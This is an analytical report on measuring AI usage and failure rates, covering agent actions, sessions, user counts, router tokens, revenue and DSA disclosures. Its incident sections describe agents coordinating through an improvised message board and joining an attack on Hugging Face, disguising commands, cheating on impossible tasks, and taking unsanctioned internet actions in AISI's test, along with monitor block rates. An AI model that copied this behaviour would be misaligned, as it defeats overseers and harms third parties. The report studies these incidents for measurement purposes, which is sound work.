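| Commands | 1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| File changes, including new scripts | 1,001 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Messages to other agents | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Runs | 1 | 1 | 1 or 11 |

If an agent deletes 1,000 photos from the wrong folder, a log of its tool calls contains one failure in two actions if it used a script, and 1,000 failures in 1,000 actions if it deleted the photos one by one. The user loses the same photos either way. The number of file changes is the best measure of the damage, but neither that number nor the count of tool calls shows that the agent made only one mistake.

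Hours of operation are just as ambiguous, because ten agents working in parallel for an hour can be counted as one hour or as ten agent-hours. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of Codex users among its own staff regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, an average of more than 2.5 agents running at any given time over 24 hours.

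OpenAI also measures tasks by how long they would take a person. In May 2026, 25.6% of a sample of individual Codex users made at least one request that an AI model judged to be more than eight hours of human work. This percentage doesn't show how long the agents ran or how common such requests were. For example, if each user made 50 requests and 0.6% of requests were that large, about 26% of users would have made at least one.

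A log can also put an action in the wrong category. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by creating folders on a server meant to supply them with software packages. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the case in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A log that sorted actions by tool would probably have listed those messages as software installation. METR also found that in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, agents had disguised some commands as others. Disguising commands on this small scale would hardly change a total, but it could hide the rare actions that investigators most want to count.

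Some logged actions are never carried out. Claude Code by default asks the user to approve each action, so a log may contain a dangerous command that the user refused. That command should be included when counting what the model attempted, but not when counting lost files.

### Anthropic's sample of tool calls

For its autonomy study, Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API in late 2025 and early 2026 and had Claude classify them. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

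The 0.8% figure can be used to estimate how many actions are irreversible. If an API handled a billion tool calls a week, 8 million of them would be irreversible. A failure in one of every 10,000 irreversible actions would mean 800 failures a week, whereas applying the same rate to all billion calls would give 100,000. Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of tool calls its API handles, so the actual number of irreversible actions is unknown.

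The number of irreversible actions is also the wrong denominator for some failures. An agent that shows a patient's medical records to the wrong person does lasting harm, even if a classifier labels looking up a record as reversible.

With nearly a million calls, the sampling error on the 0.8% is only about ±0.02 percentage points. Classification errors could be much larger. If Claude had wrongly labelled one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, those errors would account for 0.5 of the 0.8 percentage points. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but it couldn't inspect the underlying calls because of privacy rules. It found that Claude sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the 73% figure for human involvement is best treated as an upper limit.

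Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades in its sample of agent actions took place. It also believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests, which would inflate the count of risky actions in ordinary use.

Sampling individual calls also gives more weight to long runs. Suppose 990 runs take 10 actions each and 10 runs take 1,000 each. The long runs are 1% of all runs but account for about half of the actions. The 0.8% can therefore be multiplied by a number of actions but not by a number of runs.

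Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which API calls belong to the same run, so it couldn't measure how many runs include an irreversible action. These actions are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as answering customers. If they were instead spread at random, a run of 10 actions would have an 8% chance of including at least one, and a run of 200 would have an 80% chance.

### How long coding agents work

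Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code because it runs the product. It timed each turn from when Claude started working until Claude finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and then fell somewhat.

The duration of a turn is an imperfect measure of how many actions it contains, because a faster model or a team of subagents can do the same work in less time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also counts actions, using about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four prompts, and each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, though sometimes to more than 100. That makes about 40 actions per session, or roughly 16 million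 in the whole sample.

The number of actions per prompt varies with the user's expertise. A prompt led to about five actions in sessions where Claude rated the user a novice at the task, and about 12 where it rated the user an expert. If a company gained many inexperienced users, its user count could therefore grow faster than its count of actions.

These averages cover only interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges prompts with the agent. Anthropic left out non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. Non-interactive runs may well be longer, so 40 actions is a poor estimate for Claude Code as a whole.

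People don't check every action in interactive sessions either. New users let Claude work without approval for each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. For failures that a person could have stopped, the relevant denominator is the number of actions that run without approval, and their share of all actions grows as users gain experience.

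### Users of coding agents

OpenAI's count of weekly Codex users rose quickly in the first half of 2026. It was 1.6 million in early March, according to Kahn's *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (2026). Neowin's *OpenAI's Codex hits 4 million weekly active users* reports that it rose from 3 million to 4 million within two weeks in April. By 2 June it had passed 5 million, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

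Google's Antigravity, a platform for building software with agents, had more than 2.4 million weekly users in July, according to Pichai. Anthropic's autonomy study reports that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, but gives no starting number. The 235,000 people in Anthropic's study of sessions are only a sample.

| Product | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
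| Codex | 1.6 million weekly users | Early Mar 2026 | Kahn |
| Codex | 3 million weekly users | Early Apr 2026 | Neowin |
| Codex | 4 million weekly users | Later in Apr 2026 | Neowin |
| Codex | More than 5 million weekly users | 2 Jun 2026 | OpenAI |
| Antigravity | More than 2.4 million weekly users | 22 Jul 2026 | Pichai |
| Claude Code | User base doubled in about six weeks | Mid-Feb 2026 | Anthropic |

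Estimating actions from the number of users also requires the number of prompts per user and actions per prompt. If 5 million Codex users each sent 20 prompts a week, and each prompt led to 10 actions, Codex would take a billion actions a week. At 100 prompts per user, it would take 5 billion. Both prompt counts are guesses, and the figure of 10 actions per prompt comes from Claude Code, a competitor's product.

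By June, about 20% of Codex users were knowledge workers rather than developers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. They mostly use Codex for work such as reports and spreadsheets, so the number of actions per prompt and the share of actions that are irreversible may differ from what Anthropic measured in coding.

### Use inside AI companies

Public user counts are almost no help in estimating how much AI companies use their own agents. A few thousand employees add very little to a count of 5 million users, even if each employee runs dozens of agents. Companies also run agents in tests and training, where there may be no user to count.

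Anthropic released internal figures in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor, which checks every action before it happens, analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the same monitoring figures.

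If the 30,000 agents made all of those decisions, they worked about 22 million agent-hours in August and each made about 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. That is a plausible pace for an agent that reads, writes and waits for programs to finish. If one decision is roughly one action, the monitor checked as many actions that month as 25 million typical Claude Code sessions contain.

The monitor blocked one in 47,000 of a billion decisions in August, which is about 21,000, or nearly 700 a day. This is not a count of failures, because the monitor may have blocked harmless actions and let harmful ones through, and the blocked actions did no damage. The rate also depends on how strict the monitor is, so a company could halve the rate by changing a setting.

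A separate system looks for problems after the agents have acted. Mint reports that this system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, on to people. The share of all transcripts that it flags can't be calculated without the total number. If the agents produced a million transcripts a week, the system would flag 10% of them, and if they produced 10 million, it would flag 1%.

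OpenAI's internal figures measure tokens rather than actions. By June 2026, Codex generated 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI staff used each week, although for the average employee, Codex's share was just over 85%. The company-wide share is higher because the people who use Codex most also use the most tokens. The median user in OpenAI's research department generated 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, so an internal estimate that is a few months old can be far too low.

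Google also uses Antigravity internally, but Pichai gave no count for that use. According to CNA, OpenAI has begun to publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, starting with six. Readers can calculate a failure rate from these six cases only if OpenAI also publishes how many runs it searched to find them.

Internal use should be counted separately because it carries different risks. Companies may run unreleased models internally, give them wider access, or switch off safeguards for a test. Applying Anthropic's rate of one blocked action in 47,000 to the billion weekly actions assumed for Codex would give about 21,000 blocked actions a week. That rate may not apply to Codex, however, because it is specific to Anthropic's monitor and Codex customers use different models for different work.

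### From actions to runs

If each action fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in a run of n actions is 1 − (1 − p)^n, as given earlier. The table uses p = 1/10,000.

| Actions in the run | Example | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | One typical Claude Code prompt | 0.1% |
| 40 | One typical Claude Code session | 0.4% |
| 200 | A long coding run | 2.0% |
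| 1,000 | A very long run | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | A long project with many subagents | 63% |

The calculation can also convert a failure rate per run into a rate per action. If 2% of 200-action runs contain a failure, the chance of failure per action is 1 − 0.98^(1/200), or about 1 in 10,000.

The rate must apply to every action that n counts. If the failure rate of 1 in 10,000 applies only to irreversible actions, and these make up 0.8% of all actions, a 200-action run contains an average of 1.6 of them. The run's chance of a failure is then about 0.016%, or one run in 6,250, instead of one in 50.

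Using an average run length can also overstate the share of runs that contain a failure. Suppose 90% of runs take 10 actions and 10% take 1,910, for an average of 200. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, 1.8% of these runs contain a failure, close to the 2.0% for runs of exactly 200 actions. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the shares are 9.4% and 18.1%. The expected number of failures is the same whether run lengths vary or not, but when they vary, more of the failures occur together in the few long runs.

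The weakest assumption is that actions fail independently of each other. When one misunderstanding causes many failed actions, as in the photo example, fewer runs contain a failure than the formula predicts. A run may also become riskier as it goes on, as when an agent stuck on a difficult task starts trying things its user didn't ask for.

### When agents influence one another

Runs can also depend on one another. The agents that exchanged messages at OpenAI were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated. METR estimates that about 1,200 of them used the shared message board and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

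Suppose each of 1,200 agents had a 1 in 1,000 chance of joining an attack. If they acted independently, the expected number joining would be 1.2, the chance of at least one joining would be 70%, and 700 joining would be practically impossible. If all 1,200 always acted alike, the expected number would still be 1.2, but there would be no attack in 999 out of 1,000 tests, and all 1,200 agents would join in the remaining one.

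METR's account is consistent with agents influencing one another. One agent set up the message board, and more than 50 others were using it within a few hours. By the afternoon of 11 July, most of the agents active on the board had joined the attack. One coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

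The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by accident, so their behaviour would probably have been correlated even if OpenAI had prevented them from exchanging messages.

Even a weak correlation greatly reduces how much a large number of agents can show. If the outcomes of any two agents in a group of n have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

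For 1,200 agents, a correlation of 0.01 leaves an effective sample of about 92, and a correlation of 0.1 leaves about 10.

The 700 agents are 58% of the 1,200, but METR studied only agents that had found the message board, so 58% isn't the chance that an agent will join an attack. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, the 700 were 2.3% of them. An estimate of how often such attacks start should count the incident as one failure and divide by the number of experiments in which agents could have found a way to communicate. The number of agents matters for estimating how large an attack could become.

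METR's counts are approximate. Its data did not include a small part of the communication, and the transcripts were so long that METR left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

### A rate per run in AISI's test

Some reports give enough data to calculate a failure rate per run but not per action. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took nearly all of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest.

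| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Incidents occurred in 8.2% of all runs, 21% of runs with Mythos 5 and 2.9% of runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate would be about 4% to 14%. The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs, which puts an upper limit of about 7% on their pooled rate. If each of those models had about nine runs, the limit for any one of them would be almost 30%.

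A rate per action would require the total number of actions, which AISI's summary doesn't give. If the runs averaged 200 actions, the 19 cases would amount to one in about 1,300 actions. At 5,000 actions per run, they would amount to one in 32,000. Even with that total, the units might not match, because each case is a distinct piece of behaviour that AISI's investigators identified and could involve dozens of tool calls.

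The runs weren't fully independent either. According to AISI, the 19 actions came mainly from one agent's sustained effort. That agent also left public messages for other agents on GitHub, a website where developers share code, and later agents found and used them. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the 4% to 14% interval.

The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents open internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its permitted scope. AISI writes that these models are not commercially available in the configurations it tested, and that it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

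The right denominator for AISI's rate is therefore the number of runs that combine a hard hacking task, open internet access and disabled filters. Most of these presumably take place inside AI companies and testing institutes. Hardly any Codex runs would meet these conditions, so it would be wrong to apply the 8.2% to one run for each of Codex's 5 million weekly users and estimate 410,000 runs a week with unsanctioned actions.

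## Estimates from outside the companies: web traffic, apps, routers and surveys

When a company doesn't publish how much people use its AI, outsiders can estimate it from website visits, clicks, payments and survey answers. Each method covers only part of the total, and most count something other than messages or actions.

| Method | What it counts | What it misses | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
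| Web-traffic panels (Similarweb) | Page visits by people who share their browsing, scaled up | Phone apps and APIs | Too low for total use |
| App and device panels (Sensor Tower, Apptopia) | App use on a sample of phones, scaled up | Browsers and APIs | Too low for total use |
| Referral trackers (Ahrefs, Cloudflare) | Visits to websites from links in AI answers | Answers nobody clicks on | Far too low |
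| Model routers (OpenRouter) | Tokens that pass through the router | Companies' own apps and APIs | Too low for the market, often too high for growth |
| Surveys (Pew, Eurostat) | What people say they have used | Amounts, and AI that people don't notice | Too high if "ever used" stands in for current use |
| Telemetry (Microsoft) | Signals from a company's own software | Devices without that software | Depends on the correction |
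| Revenue | Money paid for AI | Free use | Either way, because the average price is unknown |

### Panels of browsers and phones

A web-traffic panel is a group of people who let software record which pages they open. If a panel contains one in 1,000 internet users and records 300,000 visits to a chatbot in a month, the estimate is 300 million visits. The scaling works only if panel members behave like everyone else. The estimate also doesn't give the number of messages, because a visit can contain one message or 50.

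Panels suit search engines better than chatbots because, according to Tan (2026) in *AI adjusted volume*, almost all searches happen in a browser, while people also use AI through desktop apps, APIs and messengers, where most panels can't record their prompts. Some companies use panel data to estimate how many prompts mention each topic. Those estimates can be too high in total, because one long prompt may count under several topics. If 1,000 people each ask about a flight, a hotel and a restaurant in a single prompt, the three topic counts add up to 3,000. This double counting is a real problem, though Tan works for Ahrefs, a search marketing company that sells a competing estimate.

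Traffic estimates can miss many visits, and Similarweb's figure of 279 million visits to AI Mode, mentioned earlier, may be an example. If AI Mode already had a billion monthly users in May 2026, each visiting at least once, Similarweb counted at most 28% of the visits. It may have counted only one way of reaching AI Mode.

App panels work similarly, using data that phone owners share, often combined with app-store rankings. They miss people who use a chatbot in a browser, and they count people who open the app without sending a message.

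Sensor Tower's estimate of a billion monthly users for ChatGPT's app is hard to check because OpenAI counts weekly users and includes people who use ChatGPT in a browser. The estimate could be hundreds of millions too high or too low without contradicting the nearly 1 billion weekly users that PYMNTS reported for July.

### Surveys and telemetry

Surveys count people, so they avoid counting someone with several accounts more than once. A Pew Research Center study published in June 2026 found that 44% of US adults had used ChatGPT and 24% had used Gemini, according to NDTV Profit. The US has about 270 million adults, so 44% is roughly 119 million people. With a random sample of 5,000, the sampling error on that share would be about ±1.4 percentage points, or 3.7 million people.

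"Have used" includes people who tried ChatGPT once and never returned. OpenAI's count of 330 million US prompts a day in July 2025 allows a rough estimate of how many were active. If US users sent 25.7 messages a week, the worldwide average at the time, about 90 million weekly users would account for those prompts. That is compatible with the estimate that 119 million people had used ChatGPT at some point by 2026, although the dates are a year apart and the prompts also include those sent by minors.

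The difference matters when a failure rate covers weekly users. If 0.15% of 90 million weekly users encountered some failure, that would be 135,000 people. Applying the same rate to everyone who had ever used ChatGPT would give about 179,000.

Surveys are weaker for AI that people don't choose to use. The same Pew study found that 42% of adults had used chatbots to look for information, but someone who reads an AI Overview may not think of it as using AI. People are also unlikely to remember how many messages they sent last month. Surveys of AI use by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, have the same limits.

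Microsoft's reports on AI diffusion, the spread of AI use in each country, draw on telemetry, which is usage data that software sends back to its maker. Telemetry doesn't rely on users' memory, but Microsoft has to estimate AI use on devices it can't observe. Suppose 30% of a country's people use a Windows computer and 40% of those users use AI. If everyone else uses AI at the same rate, the national share is 40%. If they use it at half that rate, the share is 26%, and if they never use it, 12%. The adjustment for unobserved devices is largest in countries where most people go online only by phone.

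### Referral trackers and the comparison with Google

A referral tracker counts visitors who reach a website by clicking a link elsewhere. Ahrefs collects this data from sites that install its free analytics tool. Cloudflare can count referrals without a separate tool, but only for the many sites whose traffic its network handles.

In October 2026, Google supplied 24.74% of the traffic to the 118,671 sites that Ahrefs tracked, about 69 times ChatGPT's 0.36%, according to Search Engine Journal. The ratio was about 220 in an earlier edition of the Ahrefs data, described in PPC Land's *ChatGPT traffic reaches 0.19% while Google maintains 41.9% share*. That edition covered only 44,421 sites, all with data for every month, so some of the change may come from the larger set of sites.

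The ratio of visitors is a poor guide to the ratio of questions, because ChatGPT can answer a question without sending anyone to a website. In Peec AI's *The real search engine market share of ChatGPT*, the calculation starts with 4,135 clicks from Google and 24 from ChatGPT. If 40% of Google searches lead to a click, the Google clicks represent 10,338 searches. The number of ChatGPT searches depends on the assumed click rate:

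| Assumed ChatGPT click rate | ChatGPT searches | Compared with Google |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 240 | 2.3% |
| 5% | 480 | 4.6% |
| 2% | 1,200 | 12% |

Peec AI prefers a rate of about 5%, based partly on measurements of Google's AI Mode. It also multiplies 2.5 billion daily ChatGPT prompts by the 24% that sought information, which gives about 600 million searches a day, or 4.3% of Google's. It cites the agreement between the two methods as evidence that its range of 4–12% is robust. But the agreement depends on choosing 5%, and people may click less often in ChatGPT than in AI Mode.

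Ahrefs' own estimate of ChatGPT's search volume uses message counts. Stox's *ChatGPT Has 12% of Google's Search Volume* compares ChatGPT's 2.5 billion prompts a day with Google's 13.7 billion searches. ChatGPT's total is 18% of Google's, but many prompts ask for essays or other things people never used a search engine for, so the 12% estimate depends on how many prompts count as searches.

| Which prompts count as searches | Share of prompts | Prompts a day | Compared with Google |
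|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking information, as classified in the ChatGPT usage study | 24% | 600 million | 4.4% |
| "Asking", the study's broader category | 51.6% | 1.29 billion | 9.4% |
| Stox's own classification | 65% | 1.625 billion | 11.9% |

Stox argues that the researchers' categories are too narrow because people also use Google for translation, calculations and help with code. The objection is reasonable, but the 65% figure is Stox's judgement after looking at the study's examples, and no one appears to have tested it on a sample of messages.

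The prompt count was also out of date, since it came from July 2025 and Ahrefs published the estimate in February 2026. OpenAI's later figure, about one-fifth of Google's searches, is 1.7 times Ahrefs' 12%. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by the same factor between July 2025 and November 2026, so growth alone could explain the gap. The definitions also differ, since OpenAI counts questions that make ChatGPT search the web, while Ahrefs counts questions people might once have asked Google.

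An older estimate is easier to test. In early 2025, seoClarity, another search marketing company, estimated that ChatGPT handled 1.2 to 1.4 billion search-like tasks a day. The usage study later put all messages on consumer plans at 2.63 billion a day in June 2025. If 24% of them sought information, there were about 630 million such messages, roughly half of seoClarity's estimate. The estimate was probably further off for early 2025, when there were fewer messages. Counting the broader "asking" category instead gives 1.36 billion for June, which is within seoClarity's range, so the estimate's apparent accuracy depends on which messages count as search-like.

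Ahrefs also estimates how many prompts concern a particular topic. According to Tan, it multiplies the Google search volume of a related keyword by a ratio derived from referral traffic. If Ahrefs used the October shares directly, it would estimate about 1,450 ChatGPT prompts for a keyword with 100,000 Google searches, compared with 12,000 using Stox's 12%. Tan recommends the metric for comparing topics and warns against using it to estimate the size of the whole market.

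### OpenRouter

A model router lets developers send requests to many companies' models through a single API. The largest public dataset from a router is in *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z. *State of AI* analyses more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic, using records of each request's time, model and token count, but not its text.

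OpenRouter also publishes current totals, which news outlets report every week. The most recent is 252 trillion tokens for 23–29 November 2026, reported in *DeepSeek，刷新纪录* (刘, 2026) and etnet's *中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026). Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives the total for the week before. 一色 read two of the earlier totals off OpenRouter's chart for *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超 今も加速する「AI共通API」について私たちが知るべきこと*, and two more come from *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* by Walker, OpenRouter's head of insights.

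| Period | Trillion tokens a week | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 0.5 | Walker |
| Week of 8 September 2025 | 4.9 | 一色 |
| Week of 1 December 2025 | 6.18 | 刘 |
| 31 August–6 September 2026 | 115 | 一色 |
| Late September 2026 | 164 | Walker |
| 16–22 November 2026 | 210 | Yicai Global |
| 23–29 November 2026 | 252 | 刘; etnet |

The public totals may leave out some traffic. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) says the company excludes requests that users or apps keep private from its token counts. In the post announcing the study, also called *State of AI*, Aubakirova and Midha (2025) wrote that OpenRouter had processed more than a trillion tokens every day the previous week. That is over 7 trillion for the week, compared with 6.18 trillion in the table for the week of the announcement. Private requests could account for the difference.

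News reports sometimes present OpenRouter's total as the world's. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, for example, describes OpenRouter's 172 trillion tokens for the week of 5–11 October as the amount AI models processed worldwide. Google's APIs alone processed 32 billion tokens a minute that month, or about 323 trillion a week. Adding the two totals could count some tokens twice, because a request sent to a Gemini model through OpenRouter may appear in both.

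OpenRouter has also grown much faster than Google's APIs, with traffic rising about 35-fold in a year while Google's rose 4.6-fold. OpenRouter's September 2025 total was about 7% of Google's October 2025 rate of 71 trillion tokens a week, and a year later it was 53% of Google's rate. Multiplying an old figure for another company by OpenRouter's growth would therefore give far too high an estimate.

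Some of OpenRouter's growth comes from cheap or free models. 一色 cites reports that a free model called Ox Alpha reached 17.5 trillion tokens a week within days of its launch in August 2026. According to 刘, one DeepSeek model accounted for about 35 trillion of the 42 trillion tokens that OpenRouter added in the last week of November.

A router attracts people who like to switch models. One daily OpenRouter user, 一色, values being able to change models by editing one name in a program, and has relied on free models for about half a year. A company that runs a large product on a single model may pay less by buying directly, because OpenRouter charges a fee when customers buy credit. YipitData, a market research company, says OpenRouter's users are probably price-sensitive and quick to move to cheaper models.

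Their tasks also differ from those of ordinary chatbot users. Aubakirova and colleagues found that more than half of the tokens processed by open models went to roleplay, such as interactive stories and games. Across all models, programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late that year. The researchers call the platform a "representative" view of AI use but acknowledge that it leaves out enterprise use and models that people run on their own computers.

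OpenRouter labelled these tasks by classifying about 0.25% of prompts, taken from users who had agreed to share data in return for lower prices. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters, which in an agent's request may contain only standing instructions. Users' tasks could also affect whether they agree to share data, so the task percentages are less reliable than the token totals.

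The study also reports the average number of tokens per request, which Google's and OpenAI's announcements don't include. This average rose from under 2,000 in late 2023 to more than 5,400 in late 2025. If requests to Google's APIs also averaged 5,400 tokens, the APIs' 848 trillion tokens in May 2026 would represent about 157 billion model calls. But programming requests on OpenRouter often had more than 20,000 input tokens. At 20,000 tokens per call, Google's total would represent about 42 billion calls.

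According to Walker, agents were using about 131 trillion of OpenRouter's 164 trillion weekly tokens by late September 2026, and people were using 18 trillion. The remaining 15 trillion are unexplained. Even if people used all of those, only a fifth of the total would be relevant to failures in ordinary conversations, and those tokens would still need to be converted into messages.

### From revenue to tokens

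Another way to estimate the number of tokens is to divide a company's revenue by its average price per token. In August 2026, Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so it can be well above what the company earned over the past twelve months.

Anthropic's S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, gives firmer numbers for earlier months. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (Kahawatungu) reports that $11.56 billion of it came in the second quarter and that the filing left the run rate blank. At the second quarter's average pace, revenue would be $46 billion a year, so $65 billion would be about 40% higher. That is plausible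 for a company whose revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second, although *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that growth slowed in the third quarter.

The table applies four possible average prices to the $65 billion. Two are round numbers and two come from OpenRouter.

| Price per million tokens | Tokens a year | Tokens a month |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 13 quadrillion | 1.1 quadrillion |
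| $1.94 (Claude Sonnet 4 on OpenRouter, 2025) | 34 quadrillion | 2.8 quadrillion |
| $1 | 65 quadrillion | 5.4 quadrillion |
| $0.14 (average on OpenRouter, September 2026) | 464 quadrillion | 39 quadrillion |

The estimate in the last row is probably far too high. It would mean Anthropic processed 12 times as many tokens as all of Google's products did in May 2026. OpenRouter's average price is low because so much of its traffic goes to open models, which *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a study of OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure data, found to be 90% cheaper than comparable closed ones. The other three prices are plausible but differ by a factor of five.

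Caching alone can change the average price per token severalfold. Suppose a model costs $5 per million input tokens, $25 per million output tokens and $0.50 per million cached input tokens. A short chat reply with 600 tokens of input and 300 of output would cost about one cent, or $11.67 per million tokens. The 200-action coding run described earlier used 22.2 million tokens, nearly all of them repeated input. Without caching, it would cost $112, or about $5 per million tokens. If a cache supplied all the repeated input, it would cost about $13, or $0.60 per million.

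Caching is common enough for this to matter. Walker reports that 88% of agent traffic to the newest models on OpenRouter comes from a cache. For three popular open models, customers paid 43% to 89% less than the equivalent list price.

Subscriptions make the average price per token even harder to estimate. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay by use, but also sells subscriptions. On a $20 monthly plan, someone who uses a million tokens a month pays $20 per million, while someone who uses 200 million pays $0.10 per million. Free users add tokens without adding revenue, and large customers may negotiate discounts that outsiders can't see.

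Prices also fall over time, so revenue can grow much more slowly than use. YipitData reports that Anthropic cut the price of its Opus model by 67% in late 2025, which means the same spending buys three times as many tokens. Walker found that among AI startups already spending at least $100 on OpenRouter in September 2025, token use had since grown 18-fold and spending only about fivefold.

For failures that occur once per task, dividing revenue by the price of a task is better than first converting the revenue into tokens. At the example prices, $65 billion would pay for about 6.2 trillion short replies or 4.9 billion cached coding runs. Those totals differ by a factor of about 1,300, compared with 25,000 when starting from a token count, because repeated input adds much less to the price than to the number of tokens. At one failure per 100,000 tasks, there would be 62 million failures a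 year for the replies and 49,000 for the coding runs.

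## What the law makes providers report about users and reach

Few laws make an AI company disclose how much people use its products. The main exception is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, which applies to ChatGPT's search feature. Most newer AI laws require companies to report incidents rather than usage, so the reports can provide the number of failures but not the amount of use to divide it by.

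| Law | What companies owe | To whom | When | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Average monthly active recipients in the EU | Everyone | Every six months | Yes |
| The same, for the largest services | The same average for each member state | Everyone | Every six months | Yes |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | Technical documentation and serious incidents | EU AI Office | On request; incidents without undue delay | No |
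| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days; usually every three months | Only an anonymised yearly report |
| California SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals by companion chatbots | Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly from July 2027 | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents | State authorities | Within 72 hours | Not individually |
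| South Korea AI Basic Act | A local representative, if a foreign service has a million daily users | The ministry in charge | On passing the threshold | No user count |
| China's draft rules on human-like AI (December 2025) | A security assessment at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | Provincial internet regulator | On passing a threshold | No user count |

### Active recipients under the Digital Services Act

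Article 24(2) of the DSA requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly active recipients in the EU at least once every six months. For a search engine, an active recipient is someone who submits a query and sees indexed information in response. AIChief gives a broader definition that counts anyone who viewed, listened to or interacted with content at least once, which is closer to the law's definition for platforms such as social networks.

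Someone who asks ChatGPT only for a poem would therefore not be an active recipient of its search feature. Someone who asks for train times and gets an answer based on a web search counts once that month, even if they ask 200 such questions.

The law's preamble says that a person who uses both the website and the app should count only once where possible, and that companies may leave out bots. It doesn't require companies to track people for this purpose, so some double counting is likely.

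| Six months to | ChatGPT search, average monthly active recipients in the EU | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 31 Oct 2024 | 11.2 million | The Decoder |
| 31 Mar 2025 | 41.3 million | The Decoder |
| 30 Sep 2025 | 120.4 million | Travel Tomorrow |
| 31 Mar 2026 | 159.1 million | Vermeulen and Lemoine |
| 30 Sep 2026 | 185.6 million | OpenAI |

The latest figure comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a help page that shows only the current figure. Earlier figures are available mainly in news reports and archived copies. For example, The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* took the 11.2 million from an archived screenshot, and Travel Tomorrow reproduced a social media post that quoted the October 2025 notice.

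The early growth came partly from OpenAI opening the feature to more people. ChatGPT search launched for paying users at the end of October 2024, opened to free accounts in December and stopped requiring a login in February 2025. The count could therefore have risen steeply even if the number of people using ChatGPT in the EU had stayed the same.

The 185.6 million recipients would be about 41% of the EU's roughly 450 million people if each were a different person. Apart from any double counting, the figure is also a lower limit on ChatGPT's monthly users in the EU, because everyone who uses the search feature also uses ChatGPT. It can be used directly as the denominator for failures per search user per month. If one search user in 1,000 received a dangerous answer in a month, that would be 185,600 people.

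Calculating a failure rate per answer also requires the number of searches per person, which OpenAI doesn't publish. If 185.6 million people each received five search answers a month, the total would be 928 million, and a failure rate of one in 100,000 answers would produce about 9,300 failures a month. If they each received 50, the same rate would produce about 93,000.

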